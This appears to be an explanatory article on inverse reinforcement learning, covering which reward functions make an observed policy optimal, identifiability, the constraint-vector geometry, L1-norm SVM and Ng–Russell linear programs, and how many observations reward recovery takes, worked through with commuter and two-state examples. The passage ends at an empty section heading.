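# How many observations it takes to recover a reward function from behaviour, and what this means for learning values

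## What does it mean to recover a reward from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function, a numerical statement of what an agent is trying to achieve, from the agent's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a programmer supplies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. IRL is called inverse because it starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward that would account for it. How much one has to observe to get a reliable answer depends on what counts as a right answer and on what one can observe.

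### A decision problem with the reward left out

Most of the theory describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choices made step by step. For example, a commuter can be in one of three states: at the junction near her home, in a queue on the motorway, or at the office. At the junction she has two actions, taking the motorway or the back streets. The transition probabilities are the chances of reaching each next state from a given state under a given action. Suppose the motorway takes her to the office with probability 0.8 and into the queue with probability 0.2. The back streets take her to the office with probability 0.5 and otherwise back to the junction. From the queue she reaches the office with probability 0.5 at each step, whatever she does, and once at the office she stays there.

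The reward R(s) is a number attached to each state s. In some papers it also depends on the action. For the commuter, the office might be worth 1 per step, the junction 0 and the queue −1. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away is worth nine tenths as much as the same reward now. A policy π determines which action the agent takes in each state. The commuter's policy is to take the motorway every time.

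Two functions measure how good a policy is. The value function gives the expected discounted reward from following π, starting in state s:

V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

The Q function gives the same quantity for an agent who takes some action a first and follows π from then on:

Q^π(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and P(s′ | s, a) is the transition probability. In the example the office is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The queue is worth about 6.36, and the junction about 8.35 if she always takes the motorway. Trying the back streets once, and then going back to her habit, is worth about 8.26.

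So her habit is optimal, though not by much. The general test is Bellman optimality: in no state would a different action raise the expected discounted reward. As a formula,

Q^π(s, π(s)) ≥ Q^π(s, a) for every state s and every action a.

The condition only looks at single departures from the policy, yet it is enough to guarantee that no other policy, however elaborate, does better.

Now cover up the three reward numbers and keep everything else. An observer sees the commuter take the motorway every morning, assumes that she chooses well, and wants to know how she feels about queues. If the office is worth 1 and the junction 0, the arithmetic above makes the motorway optimal for any queue reward of −1.5 or more. Her behaviour therefore rules out a violent hatred of queues. It doesn't separate mild dislike from indifference, or even from pleasure. (In general, each action that the agent passes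 up puts one linear inequality on the reward.)

### Where the problem came from, and why anyone wants a reward

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) traces the problem to a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell, who hoped for computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to write by hand. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal and derived three algorithms for picking one. Two of the algorithms assume that the entire policy is known. The third uses a finite set of observed trajectories, which are records of the states an agent passed through and the actions it took. The paper also identified the main difficulty, degeneracy, which means that a large set of rewards fits the same behaviour.

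Ng and Russell had an engineering motive as well as a scientific one. They wanted to give an artificial agent a reward it could use to act well. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that people are uncomfortable describing their goals but fairly comfortable showing what they think is the right behaviour. This explains why researchers use demonstrations, but not yet why they recover a reward from them, since they could instead train a machine to copy the demonstrated actions, an approach known as behaviour cloning.

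The usual reason for recovering a reward, rather than copying behaviour, is that the reward carries over to situations the demonstrations never covered. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a robot learning to cross a city quickly from an expert's routes. A robot that copies the expert's turns has no guidance at an intersection the expert never visited, but one that has learned the expert's preference for high speed limits and few stop signs can plan a new route. According to Arora and Doshi, Russell similarly argued that even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while the reward still applies.

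Economists recover rewards for a related reason, which is to predict how people would behave under policies that haven't been tried. They have studied nearly the same problem for decades under the name of dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the two fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. One of their examples is the Danish tax on new cars, which has long been among the highest in the world and has barely varied. Records of how Danes buy cars under that tax don't help much to predict what they would do under a much lower one, unless the economist first works out what they want from a car. Rawat and Rust also give an engineering example, a Google Maps project that fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

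Russell's transfer argument holds for the agent's actual reward, but not necessarily for the reward an algorithm returns. Suppose that the council removes some traffic lights, and the back streets now lead to the office with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5. A commuter with a queue reward of −1 should switch to the back streets, while one with a queue reward of 0 should stay on the motorway. Someone who had watched them only before the change could not have told them apart. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves more generally that, for a wide class of assumptions about how behaviour arises from reward, a learned reward is not guaranteed to have the right optimal policies after even a small change in the transition probabilities.

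### Four things "recovering the reward" can mean

The difference between the agent's own reward and one that merely fits the observed behaviour is one reason to be careful with the word "recover". Researchers use it for at least four aims, and a theorem about one may have no bearing on the others. From here on, "demonstrator" means the observed agent, which the technical papers mostly call the "expert".

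The most modest aim is to find a compatible reward, meaning one under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal. For the commuter, queue rewards of −1 and 0 are both compatible. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) addresses this task. An algorithm for it has to exclude the reward that is zero everywhere, because that reward makes every policy optimal and so doesn't explain why the demonstrator follows this one.

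A more demanding aim is to find all the compatible rewards, which together form the feasible reward set. In the example, that means finding the boundary at −1.5 and the corresponding boundaries when the other two rewards also vary. Metelli and colleagues favour this version because it postpones the choice among compatible rewards instead of settling it by some convenient rule. They call an estimated set accurate if every reward in the true set has a close neighbour in the estimated set, and vice versa.

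Someone who only wants a machine that does the job may not care about the reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for a policy that performs about as well as the demonstrator's, judged by the demonstrator's own unknown reward. They assume that this reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as minutes spent queueing and time of arrival. A policy with the same expected discounted totals of those features as the demonstrator's then earns the same score, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their algorithm may never find the demonstrator's reward.

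Finally, one may want the true reward, the one the demonstrator was actually pursuing. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) poses the problem this way, and one of its examples is a health economist who wants to know how physicians trade risk against benefit when they choose treatments. A reward that reproduced the same prescriptions but got the trade-off wrong would be useless to the economist. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) also mentions preference elicitation as a case where knowing the reward is a goal in itself. Whether behaviour can determine the true reward, even in principle, is the question of identifiability. The commuter example suggests that often it can't, since the commuter's behaviour didn't reveal their feelings about queues.

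A method can achieve one of these aims without achieving another. It may produce a policy that performs well but no usable reward. Planning with a compatible reward may not reproduce the demonstrator's policy. If the reward makes two actions exactly equal in value, the planner may pick the one the demonstrator didn't, which may be poor by the demonstrator's real standards. Whether an algorithm was the first with guarantees also depends on the aim. Komanduru and Honorio believe theirs is the first IRL algorithm with formal guarantees. That is plausible for finding a single compatible reward, but Metelli and colleagues list Abbeel and Ng among earlier work with guarantees of a different kind.

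### Counting observations

The sample complexity of a problem is the number of observations needed to guarantee a stated accuracy with a stated probability. The guarantee has the form "with at least m observations, the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ", where ε is the tolerated error and δ is the accepted probability of failure. The guarantee must allow for failure because any finite sample can be unrepresentative by chance.

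What ε measures depends on the aim. Arora and Doshi prefer to compare the values of the learned policy and the demonstrator's policy under the true reward, which is possible only in tests where the experimenter knows that reward. They consider the distance between the learned and true rewards misleading, because doubling a reward or adding a constant to it changes the numbers but not the optimal behaviour. Counting the states in which the two policies differ is also a poor measure, because one wrong action in one state can ruin the whole task. For Metelli and colleagues, ε is a distance between sets of rewards. Komanduru and Honorio require the computed reward to make the demonstrator's policy exactly optimal under the true transition probabilities, and δ bounds the chance that it doesn't. In their analysis, ε is the error in the estimated quantities used to compute the reward.

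### Watching the policy and watching the world

An observer may not know what the demonstrator does in each state or what each action leads to. Papers differ in which of these they estimate from data, so their sample counts don't always count the same thing. Ramachandran and Amir take the transition probabilities as given and learn from the demonstrator's behaviour. Metelli and colleagues estimate both the transition probabilities and the demonstrator's policy. Each of their observations contains a next state, sampled after some action in some state, and an action sampled separately from the demonstrator's policy in that same state. They assume a generative model, which is a simulator that returns a next state for any state and action the observer chooses. Kang uses a fixed log of the demonstrator's own decisions and what followed them.

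The demonstrator's policy often takes fewer observations to learn than the transition probabilities. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state, one observation of each state is enough to learn the whole policy. Even if the demonstrator's actions vary, Metelli and colleagues show that we only need to know which actions it uses in each state, not how often it uses them, because an optimal agent takes only optimal actions. Transition probabilities, however, are frequencies, and a single observation gives very little information about a frequency.

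Komanduru and Honorio assume that the policy is known completely and without error. They use all their observations to estimate the transition probabilities of every action, including those the demonstrator never takes. Those actions matter because the demonstrator's choice is optimal only if no alternative has a higher expected return. For example, the commuter's original reward, with the queue at −1, makes the motorway optimal only if the back streets succeed with a probability below about 0.56.

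For a rough estimate of how many trips are needed, suppose the observer knows every other probability and the true probability for the back streets is 0.5. An estimate within 0.06 of the truth is then enough to land on the right side of the tipping point. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an observed frequency strays from the underlying probability, 513 trips through the back streets give that accuracy with probability at least 95%. If the tipping point were half as far away, the same bound would require about four times as many trips.

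The observer can't get any of those trips by watching the commuter, because she never drives that way. Komanduru and Honorio describe estimating transition probabilities "from observed trajectories", but a log of the demonstrator's own trajectories, however long, doesn't include the actions she avoids. The observer needs records of other drivers or has to drive the back streets himself.

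## Which rewards make an observed policy optimal?

The commuter chooses not to take the back streets every morning, which limits how much she can dislike queues. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell generalised the calculation to a test for any finite MDP whose reward depends only on the state. A reward passes the test exactly when the demonstrator's policy is optimal under it. The test assumes that the observer knows the transition probabilities and the whole policy, so it shows what can be concluded without estimation error.

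### From a policy to a list of inequalities

We number the states from 1 to n and write the reward as a column R of n numbers, one per state. We call the demonstrator's choice a1 in every state, even if it is a different move in different states. The matrix P_a1 has one row per state. Row i, written P_a1(i), lists the probability of reaching each state after taking a1 in state i. P_a(i) is the corresponding list for an alternative action a.

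Under the demonstrator's policy, the value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next. For all states at once,

V = R + γP_a1 V.

Moving the V terms to one side gives (I − γP_a1)V = R, where I is the identity matrix, and so

V = (I − γP_a1)⁻¹ R.

The inverse exists as long as γ is below 1, because it equals the sum I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …, which then converges. Its entry in row i and column j is the expected number of visits to state j by an agent who starts in state i, where a visit t steps after the start counts as γ^t of a visit. The value of a starting state is the sum, over all states, of these discounted visits multiplied by the reward in each state.

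Bellman optimality compares the demonstrator's action in state i with each alternative:

R(i) + γP_a1(i)V ≥ R(i) + γP_a(i)V.

The term R(i) is on both sides because the agent collects it for being in state i, whatever it does there. Cancel it, divide by γ and substitute the formula for V:

(P_a1(i) − P_a(i)) (I − γP_a1)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every state i and every alternative action a.

This is Ng and Russell's condition. With k actions, it consists of n(k − 1) inequalities, all linear in R. The derivation requires 0 < γ < 1. If γ were 0, nothing would be left after the cancellation, because an agent that ignores the future and is rewarded only for the state it is in has no reason to prefer one action over another.

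An equivalent formulation keeps V in the inequalities as additional unknowns, so each inequality involves only one step of the process. Dong (2026) uses this formulation in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*.

To show that checking single departures is enough, let P′ be the transition matrix of any rival policy. If no single departure helps, then V ≥ R + γP′V in every state. Applying this bound to the V on the right-hand side gives V ≥ R + γP′R + γ²P′²V. As we repeat this step, the V term on the right shrinks towards zero and the other terms add up to the value of the rival policy, which therefore cannot exceed V. This is a version of the policy improvement theorem, which *Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration* (2026) credits to Howard's work of 1960.

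Ng and Russell's condition must hold "for every state i", so it tests whether a policy is optimal from every state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls such a policy uniformly optimal and distinguishes it from one that is optimal from a given starting point, which can include terrible choices in states the agent never reaches. The two notions coincide if every state has some chance of being the starting point. Otherwise, a demonstrator who cares only about her actual starting point has no reason to plan sensibly for states she will never reach, and an observer has no record of what she would do there. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, therefore require optimality only in the states that the demonstrator reaches. This leaves fewer inequalities, so more rewards are compatible with the behaviour.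 Komanduru and Honorio assume that the observer knows the complete policy, and they keep the inequalities for all states.

### Constraint vectors

Komanduru and Honorio abbreviate the part of the condition that doesn't involve the reward:

F_ai = (P_a1(i) − P_a(i)) (I − γP_a1)⁻¹.

Each F_ai, called a constraint vector, is a list of n numbers, one per state. A reward R is compatible if F_ai · R ≥ 0 for every constraint vector, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

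The j-th entry of F_ai is the number of extra discounted visits to state j, counting from the next step, that the agent makes if it takes a1 in state i rather than taking a once and then returning to its usual policy. For the commuter at the junction, the constraint vector is (−0.5, 0.2, 0.3), with the states in the order junction, queue, office. Taking the motorway therefore gives her 0.2 more discounted visits to the queue, 0.3 more to the office and 0.5 fewer to the junction.

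Her choice is optimal if 0.2 R(queue) + 0.3 R(office) ≥ 0.5 R(junction). Setting the office to 1 and the junction to 0 gives the earlier limit of −1.5 for the queue. But if all three rewards can vary, the inequality allows much stranger preferences. A commuter who values the queue at 10, the office at −6 and the junction at 0 would also take the motorway every morning, because only the motorway gives her a chance of a queue, which she likes enough to outweigh her dislike of the office.

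The entries of the commuter's vector add up to zero, and this is no accident. Each row of transition probabilities sums to 1, so each row of (I − γP_a1)⁻¹ sums to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Whatever the agent does, it has the same total amount of discounted time to spend, and more time in one state means less in another. In symbols, if **1** is the column whose entries are all 1, then

F_ai · **1** = (P_a1(i) − P_a(i)) **1** / (1 − γ) = (1 − 1) / (1 − γ) = 0.

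A constant reward, equal to the same number c in every state, therefore satisfies every inequality with equality for any policy. The zero reward is the case c = 0. It also follows that adding a constant to a compatible reward gives another compatible reward.

We can picture R as an arrow from the origin. The condition F_ai · R ≥ 0 means that the constraint vector F_ai makes an angle of at most 90 degrees with this arrow. Equivalently, F_ai lies on the arrow's side of the plane through the origin perpendicular to R, or on the plane itself. (With more than three states, the plane is a hyperplane, the same thing in higher dimensions.) R is compatible if this holds for every constraint vector, so finding a compatible reward means finding a plane through the origin with all the constraint vectors on one side or on the plane itself.

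The sum or average of two compatible rewards is also compatible, because the inequalities are linear. The compatible rewards therefore form a single connected cone with its tip at the origin.

### A two-state example

Consider a process with two states, A and B, and a discount factor of 0.5. From either state, action 1 leads to A with probability 0.2 and to B with probability 0.8, while action 2 leads to A with probability 0.6 and to B with probability 0.4. The demonstrator always takes action 1.

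Both rows of P_a1 are (0.2, 0.8). Adding up the series gives

(I − 0.5 P_a1)⁻¹ = [1.2 0.8; 0.2 1.8],

with the semicolon separating the rows. Each row sums to 2, which is 1/(1 − 0.5). The difference between the actions' transition probabilities is (0.2 − 0.6, 0.8 − 0.4) = (−0.4, 0.4), from either state. Multiplying this by the matrix gives −0.4 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 = −0.4 for the first entry and −0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.4 for the second. So both constraint vectors are (−0.4, 0.4), and the condition on the reward is

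0.4 (R(B) − R(A)) ≥ 0.

The observed policy shows only that B is worth at least as much as A. The rewards (0, 1), (−100, 3) and (7, 7) all satisfy this condition, and (1, 0) does not. Knowing what the demonstrator does in state B adds nothing to knowing what she does in state A, since the two vectors are the same. Her behaviour therefore rules out half the plane of possible rewards, and observing her for longer would not rule out any more.

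### Three regimes

Some policies have no informative explanation of this kind. Komanduru and Honorio sort all finite problems into three classes by where the origin lies relative to the convex hull of the constraint vectors. The convex hull is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. If the origin is inside the hull, the vectors point in all directions and no plane has them all on one side. If it is on the boundary, some plane keeps them all on one side, but any such plane touches some of the vectors. If it is outside, there is a plane with all the vectors strictly on one side.

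For the first regime they conclude that no nonzero reward makes the policy optimal. This is false as stated, because a constant reward of 5 makes every policy optimal. Taken literally, the first regime is also impossible. The entries of every constraint vector sum to zero, so all the vectors lie in a flat slice of the n-dimensional space, and a shape confined to that slice has no interior in the larger space. The classification works as intended if we do the geometry within the slice and read each statement about nonzero rewards as one about non-constant rewards.

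The two-state example falls in the third regime, where some compatible reward makes the demonstrator's action strictly better than every alternative. Any reward with R(B) above R(A) does this.

To get the first regime, add an action 3 that leads to A with probability 0.1 and to B with probability 0.9, and suppose the demonstrator still always takes action 1. Comparing action 1 with action 3 gives the constraint vector (0.1, −0.1), which points in the opposite direction to (−0.4, 0.4). The old vector requires B to be worth at least as much as A, and the new one requires the reverse, so only constant rewards satisfy both. Action 1's probability of reaching A lies between those of the other two actions, so if either state were better than the other, one of those actions would be better than action 1.

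The second regime, with solutions only through ties, needs more than two states if every constraint vector is nonzero. Suppose a traveller starts either at home or at a hotel and can go from either to the beach or the museum, where she then stays for good. From home she goes to the beach, and from the hotel she goes to the museum. The first choice implies that the beach is worth at least as much as the museum, and the second implies the opposite, so the two are worth the same. The reward can still be non-constant, since home and the hotel can have any value. But every reward that fits her choices makes her indifferent about where to go, so her policy is only one of several optimal ones.

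No reward can turn these ties into strict preferences. When the origin is in the hull, some weighted average of the constraint vectors F_ai is zero. For any reward R, the same weighted average of the values F_ai · R is then also zero, so they cannot all be positive.

Ties are also easily broken. If an observer estimates the transition probabilities from data, small errors will usually move a problem from the second regime into the first or the third. Komanduru and Honorio think that solving a problem in the second regime would take infinitely many samples, and they restrict their guarantee to the third.

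They also assume that no constraint vector is zero. F_ai is zero exactly when a and a1 have the same transition probabilities in state i, because (I − γP_a1)⁻¹ is invertible and so maps only the zero vector to zero. The commuter example violates this assumption because her actions in the queue and at the office don't affect what happens next. Under a state-only reward, no action there can be strictly better than another. The sensible remedy is to treat actions with identical effects as one action, which leaves only her choice at the junction.

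### Rewards that depend on the action

Letting the reward depend on the action as well as the state seems like a mild generalisation, but it changes what behaviour can show. With a reward R(i, a), the Bellman inequality becomes

R(i, a1) + γP_a1(i)V ≥ R(i, a) + γP_a(i)V.

The first terms no longer cancel. V depends only on the rewards for actions that the demonstrator takes, so if she doesn't take action a in state i, R(i, a) appears only in this inequality. The observer can always satisfy the inequality by making R(i, a) low enough. With state-only rewards, by contrast, n numbers have to satisfy all n(k − 1) inequalities.

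Every deterministic policy is optimal under some state-action reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) constructs one by giving the chosen action in each state a reward of 0 and every other action −1. The demonstrator then always earns 0, and any departure from her policy earns her less. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, suggest a variant in which the chosen action earns any positive amount and all others earn 0. This works if the amount is the same in every state, but it can fail if the amounts differ. Suppose the demonstrator always stays where she is, and staying earns 1 per step in one state and 100 per step in another. If she can move from the first state to the second, then with γ = 0.9 moving earns more in total than staying, so her policy is not optimal.

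A reward built by this recipe is compatible, but it doesn't help in a changed environment. Taking the demonstrator's old action in every state always earns the maximum of 0, whatever the transition probabilities, so an agent that plans with the 0-and-−1 reward will copy those actions just as it would under behaviour cloning.

Even state-action rewards can't express every task. Optimality is determined separately in each state, so if two actions are both optimal in each of two states, every combination of them is optimal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use this to construct tasks that no such reward captures. In one, the agent has the same two actions available in each of two states and should take a different action in each. A reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes it optimal to take the same action in both states. "Always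 walk in the same direction, whichever it is" fails on a grid for the same reason. If an observer watched someone walk only north one day and only east the next, any reward that explained both days would make it just as good to zigzag between north and east.

These cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and used a linear program to check whether some reward made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no such reward, and the share of sets that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The program compares the acceptable policies with policies that differ from an acceptable one by a single action, so it uses the same idea as Ng and Russell's condition.

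These limits concern sets of policies, however. Any single deterministic policy is optimal for some state-action reward, so the claim that the demonstrator is optimal for some such reward has no content. With state-only rewards the claim can be false. Suppose the demonstrator in the two-state example, with its original two actions, takes action 1 in state A and action 2 in state B. The constraint vectors are then (−1/3, 1/3) and (1/3, −1/3), and only constant rewards satisfy both inequalities. This is the first regime again. If we drew R(A) and R(B) at random, each of the two policies that take the same action in both states would be optimal about half the time, and the two that take different actions would almost never be optimal.

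(State-action rewards soften this contrast without removing it. Lazzati and Metelli point out that if one draws such rewards evenly from a bounded cube, some policies come out optimal more often than others, so a prior that looks neutral about rewards is not neutral about behaviour.)

The restriction to state-only rewards is even tighter if the demonstrator randomises. Cao and colleagues study agents who take every action with some probability, and better actions more often. An observer can then work out from the exact probabilities how much better one action is than another, so the inequalities become equations. They prove that a state-only reward exists only if a single list of n state values solves all the equations, and note that there are many more equations than unknowns. In the two-state example, where each action has the same effect from both states, the agent would have to choose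 action 1 equally often in A and B. No state-only reward could explain an agent who chose it 60% of the time in A and 90% of the time in B.

Such a demonstrator may still be rational. The one who takes action 1 in A and action 2 in B always chooses the action most likely to change the state, perhaps because she likes variety. A reward that depends only on the current state, A or B, can't represent that preference, but a reward for switching can. The observer could also keep the reward state-only by redefining each state to include the previous state as well as the current one. If the states also record her last action, some non-constant reward can again explain any deterministic policy in the original states, just as with state-action rewards. So when the inequalities leave only constant rewards, the demonstrator may be choosing badly, or the observer's states may leave out something she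 cares about.

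## How does the L1-regularised support vector machine choose one reward?

A policy that is optimal under one non-constant reward is optimal under infinitely many, so an algorithm that returns a single reward needs a rule for choosing among them. Komanduru and Honorio adapt their rule from the support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for sorting data into two classes. They choose a reward that makes the demonstrator's actions better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible, relative to the size of the reward.

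### Separating points with the widest margin

An SVM treats each item as a point whose coordinates are measurements. For example, Zhu, Rosset and colleagues use one in *1-norm Support Vector Machines* to tell two kinds of leukaemia apart. The measurements are the activity of 7,129 genes in each patient, so each patient is a point in 7,129 dimensions. The SVM looks for a plane with one class on each side. Usually many planes separate the classes, and the SVM picks the one with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest point. A plane far from the existing points is less likely to misclassify new points close to them.

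In IRL the points are the constraint vectors F_ai, and they all belong to one class. Komanduru and Honorio choose the reward R so that every point lies strictly on one side of the plane perpendicular to R, and as far from that plane as possible. This is a one-class SVM with a hard margin, which means it allows no exceptions.

We call F_ai · R the gap for action a in state i. It is the amount by which the demonstrator's action beats a in expected discounted reward, divided by γ. Doubling R doubles every gap, so if a reward makes all the gaps positive, we can scale it up until they are all at least 1. Komanduru and Honorio look for the smallest reward with this property:

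minimise |R(1)| + |R(2)| + … + |R(n)|

subject to F̂_ai · R ≥ 1 for every state i and every alternative action a.

The hat means that the constraint vectors come from estimated transition probabilities. The quantity to minimise is the L1 norm of R, written ‖R‖₁.

Absolute values aren't linear, but a standard trick turns this into a linear program, which off-the-shelf software solves quickly. *Exact 1-Norm Support Vector Machines via Unconstrained Convex Differentiable Minimization* (Mangasarian, 2006) uses it for two-class SVMs. We write R = u − v, where u and v are vectors of non-negative numbers, and minimise the sum of all their entries subject to F̂_ai · (u − v) ≥ 1. If u and v were both positive in some state, subtracting the smaller value from both would reduce the sum without changing R. At the minimum, therefore, at least one of the two is zero in each state i, and their sum there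 is |R(i)|. The program has 2n unknowns and n(k − 1) constraints, besides the requirement that the unknowns are non-negative.

### The margin β and the size of the reward

The more clearly a reward can make the demonstrator's actions stand out, the smaller the reward can be. Each reward with an L1 norm of 1 has a smallest gap, and we call the largest of these the margin β. (Komanduru and Honorio let β be any positive value that such a reward achieves, but the largest gives the strongest results.) A problem is in the third regime exactly when β is positive.

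With exact transition probabilities, the smallest L1 norm in the SVM program is 1/β. The proof has two halves.

Let R* be a reward with norm 1 whose gaps are all at least β. Then R*/β has gaps of at least 1, so it satisfies the constraints, and its norm is 1/β. The minimum norm is therefore at most 1/β.

Conversely, let R be any reward that satisfies the constraints, and let N be its norm. Then R/N has norm 1 and gaps of at least 1/N. The smallest gap of any reward with norm 1 is at most β, so 1/N ≤ β and therefore N ≥ 1/β.

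A large norm therefore means the problem is fragile. In one set of Komanduru and Honorio's simulated problems, β was about 0.0032, so even the smallest satisfactory reward had a norm of around 310. If just two actions in one state have nearly the same effects, β is tiny, however clear the choices are everywhere else, because no gap can exceed ‖R‖₁ times the largest entry of its constraint vector.

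### Why this norm and these constraints?

The constraints exclude every constant reward, including zero, because a constant reward makes every gap zero. They also exclude ties, so the demonstrator's policy is the only optimal policy for the resulting reward when the transition probabilities are exact.

The L1 norm tends to produce sparse rewards, which are zero in many states. If we minimised the sum of squares instead, as an ordinary SVM does, reducing a reward from 0.01 to zero would lower the total by only 0.0001. Under the L1 norm, the same change lowers the total by 0.01, as much as reducing a reward from 1 to 0.99. A linear program that has a solution also has one at a corner of its feasible region, and here the number of non-zero rewards at a corner is at most the number of constraints that hold with equality. If many constraints hold with equality, the reward may not be sparse.

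The norm also limits the damage done by estimation error. Suppose every entry of F̂_ai is within ε of the true value. Hölder's inequality, in the form needed here, states that the gap then changes by at most ε‖R‖₁, because each error multiplies one entry of R. If R̂ is the solution of the program, then

F_ai · R̂ ≥ 1 − ε‖R̂‖₁.

So R̂ is compatible with the true transition probabilities whenever its norm is at most 1/ε. Komanduru and Honorio suggest checking this condition in practice, when β is unknown, and they also start from it to derive their bound on the number of observations. The same reasoning works with a Euclidean norm, but ε must then bound the Euclidean length of the whole error vector, which can be √n times its largest entry.

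### More than one solution

In the two-state example of the previous section, both constraint vectors are (−0.4, 0.4), so the program requires 0.4 (R(B) − R(A)) ≥ 1, which means the reward of state B must exceed that of state A by at least 2.5. The margin β is 0.4, and the smallest norm is 1/0.4 = 2.5.

The reward (0, 2.5) achieves this minimum, but so do (−2.5, 0) and every mixture of the two, such as (−1.25, 1.25). *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) illustrates the ambiguity of IRL with an agent that moves from A to B, which may like B or dislike A. The L1 norm doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so the result depends on the software. Some solvers return one of the first two rewards, and others return a mixture.

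Adding a constant to R doesn't change any of the gaps, so the program uses a constant that makes the L1 norm smallest. The sum of absolute distances from a number is smallest when that number is a median, so zero is always a median of the solution's rewards. With two states, every number between the two rewards is a median, so more than one constant can minimise the norm.

The solutions differ by a constant, which affects all policies equally as long as the agent can't leave. If she can leave, the constant can change which policy is best. With γ = 0.5, always taking action 1 from state A is worth 2 under the reward (0, 2.5) and −3 under (−2.5, 0). If A also had an exit, after which she earned nothing, taking it would be worth 0 under the first reward, so she should stay, and −2.5 under the second, so she should leave.

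With three or more states, the solutions can differ by more than a constant. If the only constraint vector is (−0.5, 0.5, 0), both (−2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) are solutions. The third state is as good as the second under (−2, 0, 0), but only as good as the first under (0, 2, 0). Komanduru and Honorio's guarantee covers both solutions because it concerns only whether the demonstrator's policy is optimal.

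### Ng and Russell's linear program

Ng and Russell had already proposed a way to choose in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Their program is

maximise Σ_i min_a (F̂_ai · R) − λ‖R‖₁

subject to F̂_ai · R ≥ 0 for all i and a, and |R(i)| ≤ R_max for all i.

The program takes each state's gap to the best alternative action and adds up these gaps. The penalty λ controls how strongly the program favours sparse rewards. Without the bound R_max, it could increase the gaps forever by scaling up the reward.

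Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, point out that R_max only sets the scale of the reward, while λ affects which states have a non-zero reward. They also prove that the zero reward is a solution when λ is above a critical value, and recommend choosing λ just below that value to get the simplest useful reward.

The commuter example shows how much the inferred reward depends on λ. Her one real choice has the constraint vector (−0.5, 0.2, 0.3), whose entries correspond to the junction, the queue and the office. The table gives the rewards inferred under different rules, with R_max = 2 in Ng and Russell's program.

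| | Junction | Queue | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own reward | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| SVM, L1 norm | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| SVM, Euclidean norm | −1.32 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Ng and Russell, λ = 0.1 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ng and Russell, λ = 0.25 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ng and Russell, λ = 0.4 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Ng and Russell's program returns a reward of zero in every state when λ is above 0.5. The survey *Inverse Optimization* (2021) describes their penalty as encouraging rewards of small magnitude. But in this example, increasing the penalty sets the rewards to zero one state at a time and leaves the remaining rewards at full size.

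All the rewards in the table make the motorway optimal, but none of the inferred ones shows that she dislikes queues. Taking the motorway leads to more queueing, and the easiest way to widen the gap is to reward whatever the demonstrator's choice makes more frequent, or at least not to penalise it. Something she dislikes but puts up with for the sake of something else therefore looks like a benefit or a matter of indifference. Her own reward has a gap of only 0.1 and a norm of 2, so its margin is 0.05, a tenth of the SVM's. There is no reason for people to have the preferences that make their choices easiest to justify. When the council removes the traffic lights and the back streets succeed with probability 0.6, switching to them is optimal under her own reward, but the motorway remains optimal under all the inferred rewards in the table.

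The main difference between the two programs is that Ng and Russell's maximises a sum of gaps and the SVM maximises the smallest gap. Suppose the demonstrator faces a choice in two of three states, with constraint vectors (−0.3, 0.25, 0.05) and (0.1, −0.2, 0.1). For any λ below 0.15, Ng and Russell's program returns (−R_max, 0, R_max). The first gap is then 0.35 R_max, but the second is zero, so a small error in the estimated probabilities can make the demonstrator's action worse than the alternative. The SVM returns about (−1.4, 0, 11.4), which makes both gaps equal to 1. This difference plausibly explains why the SVM did better in Komanduru and Honorio's simulations.

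Ties between optimal actions can matter even when the observer knows the transition probabilities. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker tried Ng and Russell's program on a 16 × 16 grid with known dynamics. Planning with the recovered reward gave the demonstrator's action in 94% of the states. The program's constraints make the demonstrator's policy optimal in every state, so in the other 6% the planner presumably chose a different action that was equally good under the recovered reward.

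### Other ways to choose

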